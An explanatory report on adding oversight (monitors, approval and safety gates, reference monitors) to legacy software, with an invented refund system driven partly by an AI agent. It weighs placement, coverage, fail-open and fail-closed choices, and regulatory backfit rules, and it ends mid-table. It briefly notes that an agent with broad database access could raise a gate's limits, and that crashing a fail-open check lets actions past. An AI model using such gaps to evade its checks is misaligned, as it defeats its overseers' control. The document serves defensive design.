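# Adding oversight mechanisms to deployed software systems after the fact

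## What it means to add oversight to software already in use

An oversight mechanism is any part of a software system that lets a person or a program observe, approve, stop or correct what the system does. Retrofitting one means adding it to a system that is already in use and was designed without it. The mechanism may be as minor as a log that someone reads weekly or as intrusive as a rule that blocks payments.

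Software already in use tends to need added oversight for ordinary reasons. *Retrofitting Security into a Web-Based Information System* (Bettencourt da Cruz, Rumpe and Wimmel, 2014) mentions systems that began inside a trusted local network, old systems that their owners want to adapt, and systems that started as prototypes. Another reason is the use of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by calling tools, running commands or operating other software. An interface built for clerks may now receive thousands of requests a day from an agent. The law can also be a reason. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives such rules as one motive for working out what makes oversight effective.

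### An invented refund system

The example in the next several sections and all its numbers are invented. A retailer has a ten-year-old system for orders and refunds that makes 40,000 state changes a day. A state change is a lasting alteration to a database, a file, an account, a machine or the outside world. Issuing a refund or cancelling an order is a state change, but looking up an order is not. The changes arrive by four routes.

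| Route | What uses it | State changes a day (invented) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff console | Shop and call-centre workers, through screens | 22,000 | 55% |
| Agent interface | An AI agent that answers customers' messages | 12,000 | 30% |
| Nightly batch | A program that works through the day's queue of returns | 5,500 | 14% |
| Direct database scripts | Engineers, mostly repairing stuck orders | 500 | 1% |

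### Monitors and gates

Suppose the agent requests a refund of $180 on a coat for which the customer paid $120.

A monitor records or flags actions but does not stop them. Here it would log the refund, perhaps with an alert that the amount exceeds the payment, but the system would still send the $180.

A gate holds or refuses an action before it takes effect, and it comes in two forms. An approval gate holds the action until someone makes a decision. For example, a supervisor might check a request to refund $180 on a $120 payment and reject it, but the customer has to wait until a supervisor is available. Reviewers who face hundreds of such requests a day also tend to stop reading them closely. A safety gate applies a fixed rule, such as that no refund may exceed the original payment, and refuses the $180 refund immediately. The same rule would refuse the refund even if the retailer owed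 the customer an extra $60 for a ruined delivery, and it would allow a $120 refund for a coat the customer never returned.

Auditors have long made a similar distinction between preventive and detective controls. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the latest revision of the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) standards for federal agencies, emphasizes preventive controls and adds material on fraud and improper payments. That emphasis is easy to defend for payments, since withholding one is simpler than recovering it. However, adding a gate to a running business is riskier than adding a monitor, because a badly written gate stops refunds instead of just producing false alarms.

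Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as both monitoring and intervening, so a monitor alone does not provide it. They hold that a person can intervene only with the understanding to recognise that something needs doing and the control to do it. A clerk who reads the refund log every morning but cannot stop or correct a payment lacks that control, however good the log is.

### The reference monitor

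Computer security researchers have long asked what makes a gate trustworthy. Around 1970, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer without being able to read one another's secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Because it can refuse actions, it is a gate in this report's terms, despite its name. For the refund system, the list might let the agent read any order and issue refunds, but not alter a customer's bank details.

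Anderson required the checking mechanism to run on every access, to be tamper-proof, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Making a check run on every access is harder in an old system. The designers of a new refund system could allow one path to the payments table and put the check there. After ten years there are at least four paths, and possibly others that nobody remembers. With gates on the console and the agent interface, the retailer would cover 34,000 of the 40,000 daily changes, or 85%. The rest would bypass the check. Anderson reasons that any program that runs with the check suspended becomes part of the security apparatus, and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. That rule would cover the nightly batch and every repair script an engineer writes. A check can also run too early. Bettencourt da Cruz and colleagues point out that the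 sandbox built into the Java language usually checks access when a program creates a protected object, but does not check later uses of it. A refund console that checks a clerk's permissions only at login has the same gap.

Old permissions can make it hard to protect an oversight mechanism from tampering. Suppose the gate keeps its refund limits in the same database as the orders, and the console, the batch and the engineers all log in with an account that can write to any table, which was set up that way in the first year for convenience. Any of them could then raise the limits, by accident or on purpose, and so could an AI agent that can run database commands. The retailer could withdraw the permission, but some feature added in the fourth year probably depends on it.

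In a large system, the rules for a valid refund are spread across the console's screens, the batch program and the database. A gate that reuses all this code is as hard to verify as the code itself, but rewriting the rules for the gate may introduce errors. A common solution is a proxy, a small separate program that requests must pass through. When Bettencourt da Cruz and colleagues assessed possible protections for their own system, they also found that a protection was much harder to retrofit if it did not fit into a small, separable part of the program.

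Anderson checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against each requirement. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a rudimentary reference monitor. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that confinement. Even if the operating system is counted as the checking mechanism, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Nor was it safe from tampering, since testers had already broken into it several times.

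Anderson saw "little chance" that a system designed without security "can be made secure by retrofit". The evidence included one large system that had failed a break-in exercise. Its user and manufacturer then made more than 250 changes to the operating system. The changes and testing took 10 to 15 person-years, but a second team broke in with less than one person-week of effort. Anderson estimated that breaking into a typical system cost under $3,000, or about $8,000 once its owners had repaired every known flaw.

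That verdict concerns a hostile programmer with a legitimate account on the machine, which is close to the hardest case. Anderson was more hopeful about transaction systems, in which a user can only call one of a fixed set of functions. Anderson thought it feasible to add a checking layer to these on existing machines, as long as nobody had planted a hidden way in underneath. The study's second volume also granted that large add-on packages gave some protection where no user was hostile, though they used a lot of storage and running time. A refund agent with a handful of permitted commands is much like a transaction user, but access to a command line would make it much more like Anderson's programmer.

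Later attempts fit this split reasonably well. Gold, Linde and Cudney (1984) describe KVM/370, a retrofit of a security kernel (the small trusted core that does the checking) to IBM's VM/370 operating system. It started as a small research project in 1976, and implementation began in 1978. Six years later its builders were still developing it, and they had recommendations for designing a more efficient one. Bettencourt da Cruz and colleagues had less trouble adding security to an experimental web system that pushed fresh information to its users' screens. Some of the work was easier because the system already existed. They could try a threat out on the running system instead of imagining it, and they could rerun the existing tests to confirm that the new protections had broken nothing. They concluded that a certain level of security can be added to existing software without great overhead.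 But they had planned from the start to add security in a later round, and they stress that the existing software must have good documentation. A ten-year-old refund system may well have neither that planning nor good documentation.

### What the years of use add

Even a gate that met all of Anderson's requirements would arrive in a system with a history, and three difficulties come with that.

Soon after a system changes state, other work comes to depend on the change. Suppose the $180 refund goes out and an auditor notices three weeks later. By then the customer's bank has the money, the warehouse has resold the coat, and the accountants have closed the month. If an engineer restored the old database row, the database would no longer match what had happened. The retailer instead needs a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets one it cannot reverse, such as charging the customer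 $60. A new gate raises this problem for many records at once on its first day, because some records from the past ten years will break the rule it enforces, and other records will depend on those.

The second difficulty is data whose origin nobody recorded. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who or what produced it, and how it was altered. If the console, the agent and the batch all write to the refund database under one account, every change carries the label "app". A rule that a person must approve any agent refund above $100 cannot work on those records, because no field separates an agent's refund from a clerk's. Anderson found the same gap in most operating systems of 1972, where a service routine could not determine which program had called it and so could not judge whether the request was proper. Engineers can start labeling new records by source, but the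 existing records will still lack that information. The agent will also keep reading old order notes and acting on them, regardless of who wrote them.

Interfaces (the commands, data formats and screens through which programs interact) change gradually, and a check written for the old form stops matching the new one. Engineers call this interface drift. Suppose the safety gate refuses any agent refund above 200, a limit meant in dollars, and a later version of the agent interface sends amounts in cents. The gate now refuses everything over $2. If the new version instead sends a list of returned items with no total, the gate may find no amount to check and let every refund through, which is worse because nobody complains. A real case occurred on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. According to ThousandEyes, a database query error doubled the size of a configuration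 file for Cloudflare's bot-management system, the file exceeded a limit fixed in the code, and the traffic software crashed. Cloudflare (2025) put the disruption at about two hours and ten minutes.

### When the gate itself breaks

A gate is also software, so it will sometimes crash, run slowly or receive input it cannot read. Its builders need to decide in advance whether the actions waiting for approval should then go through unchecked (failing open) or stop until someone repairs the gate (failing closed).

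Builders who never decide whether a check should fail open or fail closed can end up with one that fails closed by accident. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, republished Google's account of one such failure as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). According to that account, engineers added another quota check on 29 May 2025 to Service Control, part of the system that checks every request from customers' programs. The region-by-region rollout caused no failures because no policy yet existed that would make the new code run. On 12 June someone inserted a policy with blank fields, and the data reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks and crashed Service Control around the world, so customers' requests failed because they could not be checked. Google's engineers needed about 40 minutes to switch the new check off everywhere, and one large region took up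 to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Among other remedies, Google promised to isolate Service Control's functions and make them fail open.

A similar fault affected a check on AI output the following February. Google Cloud (2026) traced 1 hour and 58 minutes of errors to a configuration change in the safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. The filter lost capacity, and customers got error messages instead of answers. In effect, the filter failed closed, which may well be better for a safety filter than failing open.

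Cloudflare's engineers went through their own checks case by case after the November outage. The company says its rule is to fall back on the last configuration that worked, which it calls failing stale. Where that is impossible, it chooses between failing open and failing closed according to whether reduced service is better than none. For bot detection it chose open, which seems right for a check whose absence lets some unwanted bots through for a couple of hours. Failing open is harder to justify for a check on who may log in to an account. Railways mostly have an easier choice, since a stopped train is usually a safe one. Attackers complicate the choice, because crashing a check lets them get past it if it fails open and shut the service down if it fails closed.

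The retailer also has to choose whether each route fails open or fails closed. The agent makes 12,000 changes a day, or 500 an hour if they are spread evenly. An outage as long as the one in Google's safety filter would therefore let about 980 changes through unchecked or leave them waiting. The retailer could reasonably let agent refunds under $50 fail open, with staff reviewing a list of them the next day, and make larger ones fail closed. The nightly batch can fail closed with little disruption, provided somebody restarts it before the shops open.

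## Deciding whether to retrofit, replace or leave a system alone

An organisation that finds a gap in an old system's oversight can retrofit a mechanism, replace the system with one that includes it, or leave the system alone. Leaving it alone requires no immediate spending and may be right if the system will soon be shut down. Replacing it avoids having to fit a check around old code, but the old system usually has to keep running without the check until the new one is ready, which may be later than planned.

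Safety regulators have faced this choice for decades, because nobody can rebuild a power station whenever standards improve. Their rules differ mainly in whether the regulator has to justify requiring a change or the owner has to justify keeping the old equipment.

### The US nuclear backfit rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, uses the term "backfit" for a retrofit that it requires. In its guidelines, the NRC describes backfitting as an inherent part of regulation, but one that needs a formal review first. The rule is section 50.109 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, and the government's online edition (eCFR, *Backfitting*) has the wording in force in July 2026.

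The first step is to establish whether a change is a backfit. It must alter or add to a plant's equipment or design, or to the procedures or organisation needed to design, build or run the plant. It must also result from a new or amended regulation, or a new interpretation of an old one by the regulator's staff, after a cut-off date, which for a plant with an operating licence is the date of the licence. A change that the owner makes on its own initiative is therefore not a backfit. Because procedures count as well as equipment, an order that a second operator approve certain valve changes can be a backfit, as can an order to install a new valve.

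The next step is to check whether an exception applies. The NRC can skip the cost analysis if a plant needs the change to comply with its licence, the NRC's rules or orders, or the owner's written commitments. It can also skip the analysis if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, in which case it must require the change. Another exception covers decisions about what level of protection counts as adequate. The NRC must explain in writing why it is using an exception, although in an emergency the explanation can come after the order. If several methods would achieve compliance or adequate protection, the owner can normally choose among them. If the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost in choosing among them.

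Every other backfit needs a documented analysis and has to pass two tests. First, the NRC must find that the change would bring a substantial increase in overall protection of public health and safety or of the common defence and security. The rule attaches no number to "substantial", but a change with a trivial benefit fails this test even if it is cheap. Second, the NRC must find that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant, so a very expensive change can fail even if its benefit is substantial.

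Several factors that the NRC considers apply equally well to software. One is cost, including downtime during installation and the continuing expense afterwards. Another is whether added complexity could affect safety, which is a real concern for software, since the crash of Google's Service Control began with an additional check. The NRC also considers the plant's age and design, and whether the backfit is permanent or interim.

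A retailer could follow these steps in the same order. If the law requires a check on refunds, the retailer has to comply and can consider cost only when choosing how. It might also decide never to accept a few harms, such as exposing customers' bank details, and treat checks that prevent them the same way. Other proposed checks would have to offer a substantial benefit that justified their cost. The weakness of this approach is that it depends heavily on which harms are exempt from the cost test, and a manager who wants a gate badly enough can declare it essential. The NRC has similar discretion because it can redefine adequate protection, but it has to give its reasons in writing.

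The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under an executive order of May 2025. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would, among other changes, make it harder for the NRC to require design changes during construction. Under the proposal, the NRC could no longer modify a certified design solely to increase standardisation. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated on 1 September, gives 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final version and lists no rulemaking named for the backfit rule.

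### Exemptions for existing equipment

The nuclear rule requires the regulator to justify a change. The rules for US chemical plants, aircraft designs and AI systems in the EU distribute that burden differently.

| Rule | Who must justify what | When new standards reach an old design |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear backfit rule | The regulator must justify the change | When compliance or adequate protection requires it, or a substantial benefit justifies the cost |
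| Chemical process safety | The employer must show that the old equipment is safe | When the employer cannot show that the equipment is safe without meeting them |
| Changed aircraft designs | The applicant must show that the change meets current standards or qualifies for an exception | When the applicant makes a significant change, and then only in the affected areas |
| EU AI Act, Article 111 | Nobody, until the design changes significantly or a deadline arrives | After a significant design change, or by August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities |

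The chemical rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(d)(3)(iii), covers equipment built to codes no longer in general use. According to OSHAcademy's training page *Equipment in the Process*, an employer that keeps such equipment has to establish, and put in writing, that its design, upkeep, inspection, testing and operation are all safe. In a letter to an engineering firm, the US workplace safety regulator OSHA (1998) applied this rule to a pressure vessel built to a 1972 code. The vessel can stay in service, but the employer must record how the old code differs from the latest one and show that the vessel is still suitable for its intended use. An employer who cannot show this must take the vessel out of service.

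Two of the letter's answers suit old software particularly well. The first is that if a vessel's use has changed since it was built, the employer must assess the new use too. The retailer's designers built the refund interface for clerks, but an AI agent now uses it, so ten years of clerks using it without serious trouble is weak evidence that it is safe for the agent. The second is that if no documents survive on a vessel's material or welds, OSHA allows engineers to redo the strength calculations using the lowest values for those variables. The equivalent for software would be to assume that an undocumented component has every permission its account allows.

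Aviation regulators focus on the change rather than the old equipment. When a manufacturer applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to alter an approved aircraft design, eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* (Title 14, section 21.101) requires the change and the areas it affects to meet the standards in force on the application date. The manufacturer can use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. It can also use them for parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, or where meeting the new standard would be impractical or would not materially improve safety. It cannot use standards older than those in the original approval. An application for a large transport aircraft expires after five years, and a manufacturer that still wants approval must then accept a later date for the standards.

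A change is automatically significant if the aircraft loses its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original approval no longer hold. Otherwise, the FAA judges the change together with all previous relevant design changes. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the original rule was introduced in 2000 because small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product. The 2000 wording was too broad because it required applicants to show that the whole changed product complied. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) limited the requirement to the change and the areas it affects.

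For software, the test about assumptions is the most useful part of the rule. If the designers of the refund interface assumed that a person would read each screen before pressing a button, giving an AI agent access breaks that assumption even if the code stays the same.

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems already on the market, and the EU changed its dates in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, largely because the supporting technical standards were late. These requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their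 own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

A high-risk system in use before the relevant date is exempt from the requirements unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. The Act's bans still apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated text, also lists deadlines of 2 August 2027 for providers of general-purpose AI models marketed before 2 August 2025, and 31 December 2030 for AI components of certain large EU databases.

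The exemption covers a type and model, so one lawful sale before the deadline lets a provider keep selling identical copies afterwards. It is less clear which changes end the exemption. The 2026 regulation's preamble allows those sales as long as the design "remains unchanged", but requires full compliance only after a "significant" change, and does not specify how to treat small changes. The preamble to the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This test is hard to apply to an old system, which may never have had a conformity assessment. Article 111 also lacks the FAA's wording about cumulative changes, so a provider that updates a model every month could argue that no single update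 was significant.

A refund agent is probably not a high-risk system under the Act. For systems that are, the exemption gives operators a reason not to improve them. An operator that redesigned an old recruitment system to add an approval step might have to comply with the whole Act, while one that left the system alone would not.

### The dispute over retrofitting security

Bettencourt da Cruz and colleagues report a general belief among software engineers that retrofitting security is extremely hard, and that the usual advice is often not to try. One reason is that security depends on how all the parts of a system work together, so a single weakness can defeat protections everywhere else. Anderson reached much the same conclusion in 1972. If this advice is right, an owner who needs security should replace the system.

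The Munich group did it anyway with their experimental web system, using a method meant to fit the work to a budget. They first drew a tree that divided all possible threats into narrower and narrower classes, down to single threats or very small groups. They then rated each threat by the damage it could do and the effort an attacker would need, preferably both in money. Next, they sketched a countermeasure for every threat, however minor, and estimated the effort of building it. They chose which threats to counter only after making these estimates.

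That order was the main departure from the strictly sequential method they had started with. Waiting until they had costed the countermeasures added a little work. But the cost of a countermeasure in an existing system depends heavily on the old design, so a serious threat may be cheap to stop and a less serious one very expensive.

Here is how the method might work for the retailer, with invented figures. Bad refunds cost it $600,000 in an average year. Refunds larger than the original payment account for $250,000, duplicate refunds for $110,000, and refunds for goods that never came back for $240,000. A safety gate could stop the first two by comparing each refund request with the payment record. It would cost $900,000 to build and $100,000 a year to run. Stopping the third would require a connection between the refund system and the warehouse's scanners, which would cost $2 million to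 build and $150,000 a year to run. Even if the connection stopped every such refund, it would save only $90,000 a year after running costs, too little to repay the $2 million within twenty years. The retailer should therefore consider the gate and accept some losses from unreturned goods.

The Munich group's success with a prototype that they had always planned to secure does not settle the dispute. Their paper gives no cost figures and describes no attempt to break into the finished system, a test that the repaired system in Anderson's study failed. The group also aimed for the best protection their budget would buy, which is a lower standard than Anderson's. That standard is reasonable for a retailer mainly worried about mistaken refunds, but not for one whose AI agent can write and run its own code.

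### Remaining life and the refund gate

The gate would prevent $360,000 of the $600,000 annual loss, or 60%. After running costs, it would save $260,000 a year and recover its $900,000 building cost in about three and a half years. Whether it is worth building depends on how long the refund system will last.

| Remaining life of the system | Losses prevented | Cost to build | Cost to run | Net result (all invented) |
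|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $720,000 | $900,000 | $200,000 | –$380,000 |
| 4 years | $1,440,000 | $900,000 | $400,000 | +$140,000 |
| 10 years | $3,600,000 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | +$1,700,000 |

If the retailer plans to replace the system in two years, then on these figures it should leave the gate out and make sure the new system has one. But if the replacement arrives two years late, the gate would have been worth building. Whoever does the calculation should therefore check how late the company's last few software projects were instead of relying on the planned date.

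There may also be a cheaper way to cover the gap. The retailer could produce a daily list of refunds that exceed the payment and have a clerk recover the money. If this cost $60,000 to set up and $80,000 a year to run, and recovered $150,000 a year, the retailer would gain $80,000 over the two years. The NRC's distinction between interim and permanent backfits is useful here because an interim measure needs an end date and a reason for being temporary. Without these, the manual check may continue for years longer than intended.

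The result is also sensitive to the estimate of how much loss the gate prevents. If it stopped 30% of losses instead of 60%, it would save only $80,000 a year after running costs and take more than eleven years to pay for itself. Incomplete coverage would have a similar but smaller effect. The 60% figure assumes that the gate covers all four routes into the refund system. If it covered only the staff console and the agent interface, which carry 85% of changes, and bad refunds were spread evenly, it would prevent $306,000 in losses a year and take almost four and a half years to pay for itself. Discounting future savings at 7% a year reduces the ten-year gain from $1.7 million to about $930,000.

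### What the calculation leaves out

The $600,000 figure is an average of ordinary losses and omits events that have never happened to the retailer, such as a faulty update that makes the agent refund every order from the past year over a weekend. Suppose such an event would cost $40 million, has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, and would certainly be stopped by the gate. Preventing it is then worth an average of $200,000 a year, which turns the two-year loss of $380,000 into a gain of $20,000. If the chance is 1 in 400, the gate still loses $180,000 over two years.

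The retailer's ten years without the event cannot show which figure is right, because the chance of such a period is 95% at an annual risk of 1 in 200 and 98% at 1 in 400. Most of those years were also before the agent was introduced. An average also doesn't reflect that a $40 million loss might close the company, and later savings could not make up for that.

In such a case, limiting the worst outcome makes more sense than arguing about its probability. The retailer could cap total daily refunds at, say, twice the normal amount and hold any refunds beyond that until a manager has reviewed them. This would take much less work than the full gate, and the retailer could justify it even for a system with two years left. It resembles the NRC's exception for adequate protection, where the owner has to reach a certain level of safety and cost affects only how the owner reaches it.

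The calculation also leaves out any harm the gate might cause. If it wrongly refused 20 refunds a day and each took $10 of staff time to correct, the errors would cost $73,000 a year, and the gate would need almost five years to pay for itself. The $10 doesn't account for the customer's wait for the money or the hour they might spend on the phone.

The retailer's calculation includes only its own money and leaves out other people's losses. If the agent sends a refund to the wrong account, the customer may go without the money for weeks while the retailer's books show the correct amount paid. The nuclear rule avoids this error by setting the owner's costs against the protection of the public. Someone still has to decide how much money that protection is worth, as Britain did when it declined to fit full automatic train protection across its railways, and the people at risk may not accept the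 decision. For the refund gate, the retailer could at least include customers' losses in its calculation and ask the staff who handle complaints how large those losses are.

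## Finding every route to action and placing the check

The refund gate would prevent $360,000 of losses a year only if every refund passed through it. The retailer's engineers therefore need to list every route by which the system changes anything, then decide where on those routes to put the check.

### Listing the routes

Engineers can look for routes by reading the code, by recording live traffic, or by tracing credentials, which are the passwords, keys and other secrets that let a person or program log in.

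Engineers reading the code search for every place that writes to the orders database or sends a payment instruction to the payment company. The search can turn up a routine that runs only once a year. But engineers can only read the code they have, so they would miss a repair script on somebody's laptop or a program that another department bought from a supplier. They will also find old paths that nothing uses any more.

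Recording traffic means logging every change for several weeks, with the program and account that made it. The log shows which routes are in use and how heavily, including the script on the laptop if someone ran it during those weeks. It misses anything that did not run, so a log kept in March would not show a program that closes expired gift cards each January.

The engineers can also trace credentials by listing every account that can alter the orders database or send money, then finding every person and program that can log in with it. This can reveal a route that has never run and whose code nobody has found. For example, two people in the finance department might be able to issue refunds on the payment company's own website, without using the refund system. The list shows who could act but not what they do, and it reveals little if several programs share an account. In that case, the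 retailer could give each known program its own account and then watch the old one. Anything that still logs in with the old account is a route missing from the list.

Credentials are probably the best place to start, because the database and the payment company can each list the accounts. The traffic log then shows how each account is used, and reading the code can explain any change that is still unclear.

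The engineers should write down what they find, including any gaps. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register of every operation that changes a record, showing whether the company can reverse the operation and whether it commits the company to anyone outside. An engineer, not the AI agent, maintains the register. Each background program must either go through the control or be listed there as ungoverned.

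### Research on placing checks in existing code

Studies of Linux give some idea of how much each method misses. In the early 2000s, the Linux Security Modules project added security checks to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each check is a hook, a call to a separate module just before a sensitive operation, such as deleting a directory. The module then allows or denies the operation.

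Putting hooks deep in the kernel ties each check to the exact file or process that the operation will use. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) write in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* that this also makes it hard to know whether the hooks cover everything. Programs enter the kernel through a known set of calls, so those calls are a natural place to check, but inside the kernel any function might touch sensitive data. Edwards et al. considered it impractical to verify the hooks by hand.

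Edwards and colleagues recorded what the Linux kernel did as it ran. A modified compiler inserted a logging call before each access to important data, such as files and processes, and the hooks that check permissions logged their own decisions. The researchers assumed that most hooks were in the right place, so they looked for inconsistencies, such as an operation that was checked in one case but not in another. They found several missing checks. The Linux developers patched all but one, which they handled with a rule about how people may use certain files.

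The weakness of this approach was that the test programs exercised little of the kernel. One standard benchmark ran only about 20% of the code, so a missing check in the other 80% would not have shown up. Logging also slowed the benchmark by just over 10%, even though it sampled only one system call in 20.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, checked the same hooks by static analysis, which examines code without running it. Edwards and colleagues found the two methods complementary. Static analysis can cover every path through code that follows the language's rules on data types, but it tends to raise more false alarms. Determining which check an operation should have is also harder with static analysis.

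*Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2005) describes a later attempt to place the hooks automatically. The researchers gave their tool a version of Linux without hooks, the code of the hooks, and about 100 patterns describing what kernel code does when it performs a given operation. Writing the patterns took about a week, and the analysis took about 19 minutes. The researchers then compared the tool's choices with the existing manual placement, which others had already checked and corrected.

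| | File hooks | Socket (network) hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Locations in the manual placement | 40 | 12 |
| Hooks the tool missed | 5 | 0 |
| Locations where the tool added an unnecessary hook | 13 | 4 |

One of the five missed hooks always gives permission, so leaving it out did no harm. The other four omissions, caused by missing patterns and by one hook that the tool could not interpret, would have left operations unchecked. An unnecessary hook may refuse someone who has the right permissions, but it does not open a security hole. Even in this favourable test, with a good manual answer to compare against, the tool failed to protect one file location in ten.

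A study of the X server is closer to the retailer's situation. The X server draws windows on the screens of many Unix and Linux computers and takes requests from many applications at once. The US National Security Agency began adding access checks to it by hand in early 2003, and the work took about two years. In *Retrofitting Legacy Code for Authorization Policy Enforcement*, Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha (2006) did a similar job with software tools and a few hours of manual effort.

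Their method combined tracing with code reading. They recorded everything the server did while it opened a window, then removed whatever also appeared in recordings of other activities, such as closing a window. A recording had 53,829 entries on average, but the comparison left about 15 functions to examine for each operation. Once they knew which code performed an operation, one tool searched the whole program for the same pattern and another inserted a check at each match.

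Comparing two years with a few hours somewhat overstates the tool's advantage. The earlier team had already listed the 59 sensitive operations, and Ganapathy and colleagues protected only those that involved windows. Developers also had to write the policy for what to allow. For one operation, the tool flagged 20 functions, but only 10 performed it. If the recordings didn't include a particular way of performing an operation, the tool could miss it.

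The retailer's engineers could use the same comparison without special tools. On a test copy of the system, they could list every table and outside service that changes when a clerk issues a refund, then cross off any that also change when the clerk only views the order. Searching the code for the remaining items should lead them to most of the places that issue refunds.

Someone still has to decide which operations need a check. *Leveraging "Choice" to Automate Authorization Hook Placement*, which examines the X server and the PostgreSQL database, notes that developers often disagree about what counts as a security-sensitive operation. The retailer's staff might disagree about changes of delivery address, which move no money but determine where the next parcel goes. *Producing Hook Placements to Enforce Expected Access Control Policies* describes how programmers who want to write simpler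 policies may later remove checks that seem unnecessary, and remove too many.

### Coverage and the 500 scripts

Coverage is the share of a system's consequential actions that pass through the mechanism. Covering the nightly batch as well as the console and the agent interface would raise the retailer's coverage from 85% to almost 99%, but slightly more than 1% of consequential actions would still bypass the mechanism.

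| Route | Changes a day (invented) | Coverage once gated, adding routes in this order | Most orders that one command can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff console | 22,000 | 55% | 1 |
| Agent interface | 12,000 | 85% | 1 |
| Nightly batch | 5,500 | 99% | The whole night's queue |
| Direct database scripts | 500 | 100% | Every order on file |

The remaining 1% may account for the largest single losses. Suppose an engineer writes a script to refund 50 stuck orders but gets the date wrong, and a single command refunds 200,000 orders at an average of $60. That would cost $12 million, 20 times what bad refunds cost the retailer in an average year. A faulty agent could do comparable damage, but only through many thousands of separate requests, and a gate on the agent interface could stop it at any of them.

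The number of changes made through each route is therefore a poor guide to which one to gate next. The retailer should also consider how much one mistake on each route could cost. By that measure, it should gate the scripts before the console, even though the console makes 44 times as many changes.

The calculation also counts only the routes that the retailer knows about. For refunds, the retailer can check for missing routes against the payment company's daily statement, which lists every refund regardless of how it started. Any refund on the statement without a matching decision in the gate's log took a route that the gate does not cover. Cancelled orders and changed addresses have no such statement, so the retailer would need the database's log of changes to check them.

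### Where the check can go

A check can go inside the existing code, in a proxy in front of it, or in a separate helper process beside the system. It can also examine an AI agent's tool calls, which are the model's structured requests to run commands such as "issue refund".

| Place | What it can see | What it can stop | What it slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the code | The order, the user and the program's internal data | Any action that reaches that point in the code | Usually very little |
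| Proxy in front | The request and whoever sent it | Any request sent through the proxy | Every request, by an extra step |
| Separate helper process | Records that the system stores or publishes, often slightly late | Nothing, unless the system waits for its answer | Very little, unless it competes for the same machine |
| Agent's tool calls | The proposed command and the agent's earlier steps | Only the agent's actions | Only the agent |

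A check can enforce a rule only if it has the information the rule depends on. Ganapathy and colleagues wanted to stop people from copying text out of a top-secret window and pasting it into an unclassified one, so they had to put their check inside the X server. Copying and pasting are basic operations there, but to the operating system they are little more than messages between programs. Similarly, a proxy in front of the refund system might receive a request to refund $120 on an order, but not a record of whether the warehouse has received the coat. It would have to look that up, which takes time and adds another dependency that can fail.

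Checks inside the code can run quickly. The modified X server was 2% slower on average across 25 benchmarks, and 18% slower on the worst, but the policy in that test approved every request, so the figures exclude the time needed to evaluate real rules. The larger drawback is that engineers have to change old code in many places and maintain the changes. A proxy requires no changes to the old code, and it may be the only option for software that the retailer bought and cannot modify.

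A check on tool calls can use context that the refund system would not normally have, such as whether the agent has just read a customer's message or another customer's account. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) compares this with other ways of controlling an agent. Instructions in the prompt make a forbidden action less likely but cannot prevent it. The organisation cannot audit or update checks within the agent's own program independently of the agent. Removing a permission prevents the action but also blocks legitimate uses. The paper recommends a check outside the agent that has access to its whole sequence of steps. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment, but its point about prompts is hard to fault.

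The retailer could also check refunds where they leave the system instead of where they enter. Every refund the system issues must reach the payment company, so one gate there could cover all four routes. The gate would receive the amount and the order number, though perhaps not the name of whoever asked for the refund, and cancelled orders would never pass through it. Wherever the check goes, an action can change after it is checked and before it is executed, which is a reason to check as late as possible.

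### Measured effects of attaching an AI component

Faruk and Abdullah (2026), in *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems*, measured what happens when engineers attach a new component to old software in different ways. The component was a retrieval feature, not a gate. It finds relevant documents and has a language model answer questions from them. Their live test, published in November 2026, used one 53-line system written for the study and running on a single machine.

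They compared three designs with an unmodified copy of the old system. The first used a separate helper process that read the old system's data every two seconds and answered questions itself. The second used a small client library, which the old code called whenever it handled a request. The third put the call to the AI component directly into the old code.

| | Unmodified | Helper process | Client library | Direct call |
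|---|---|---|---|---|
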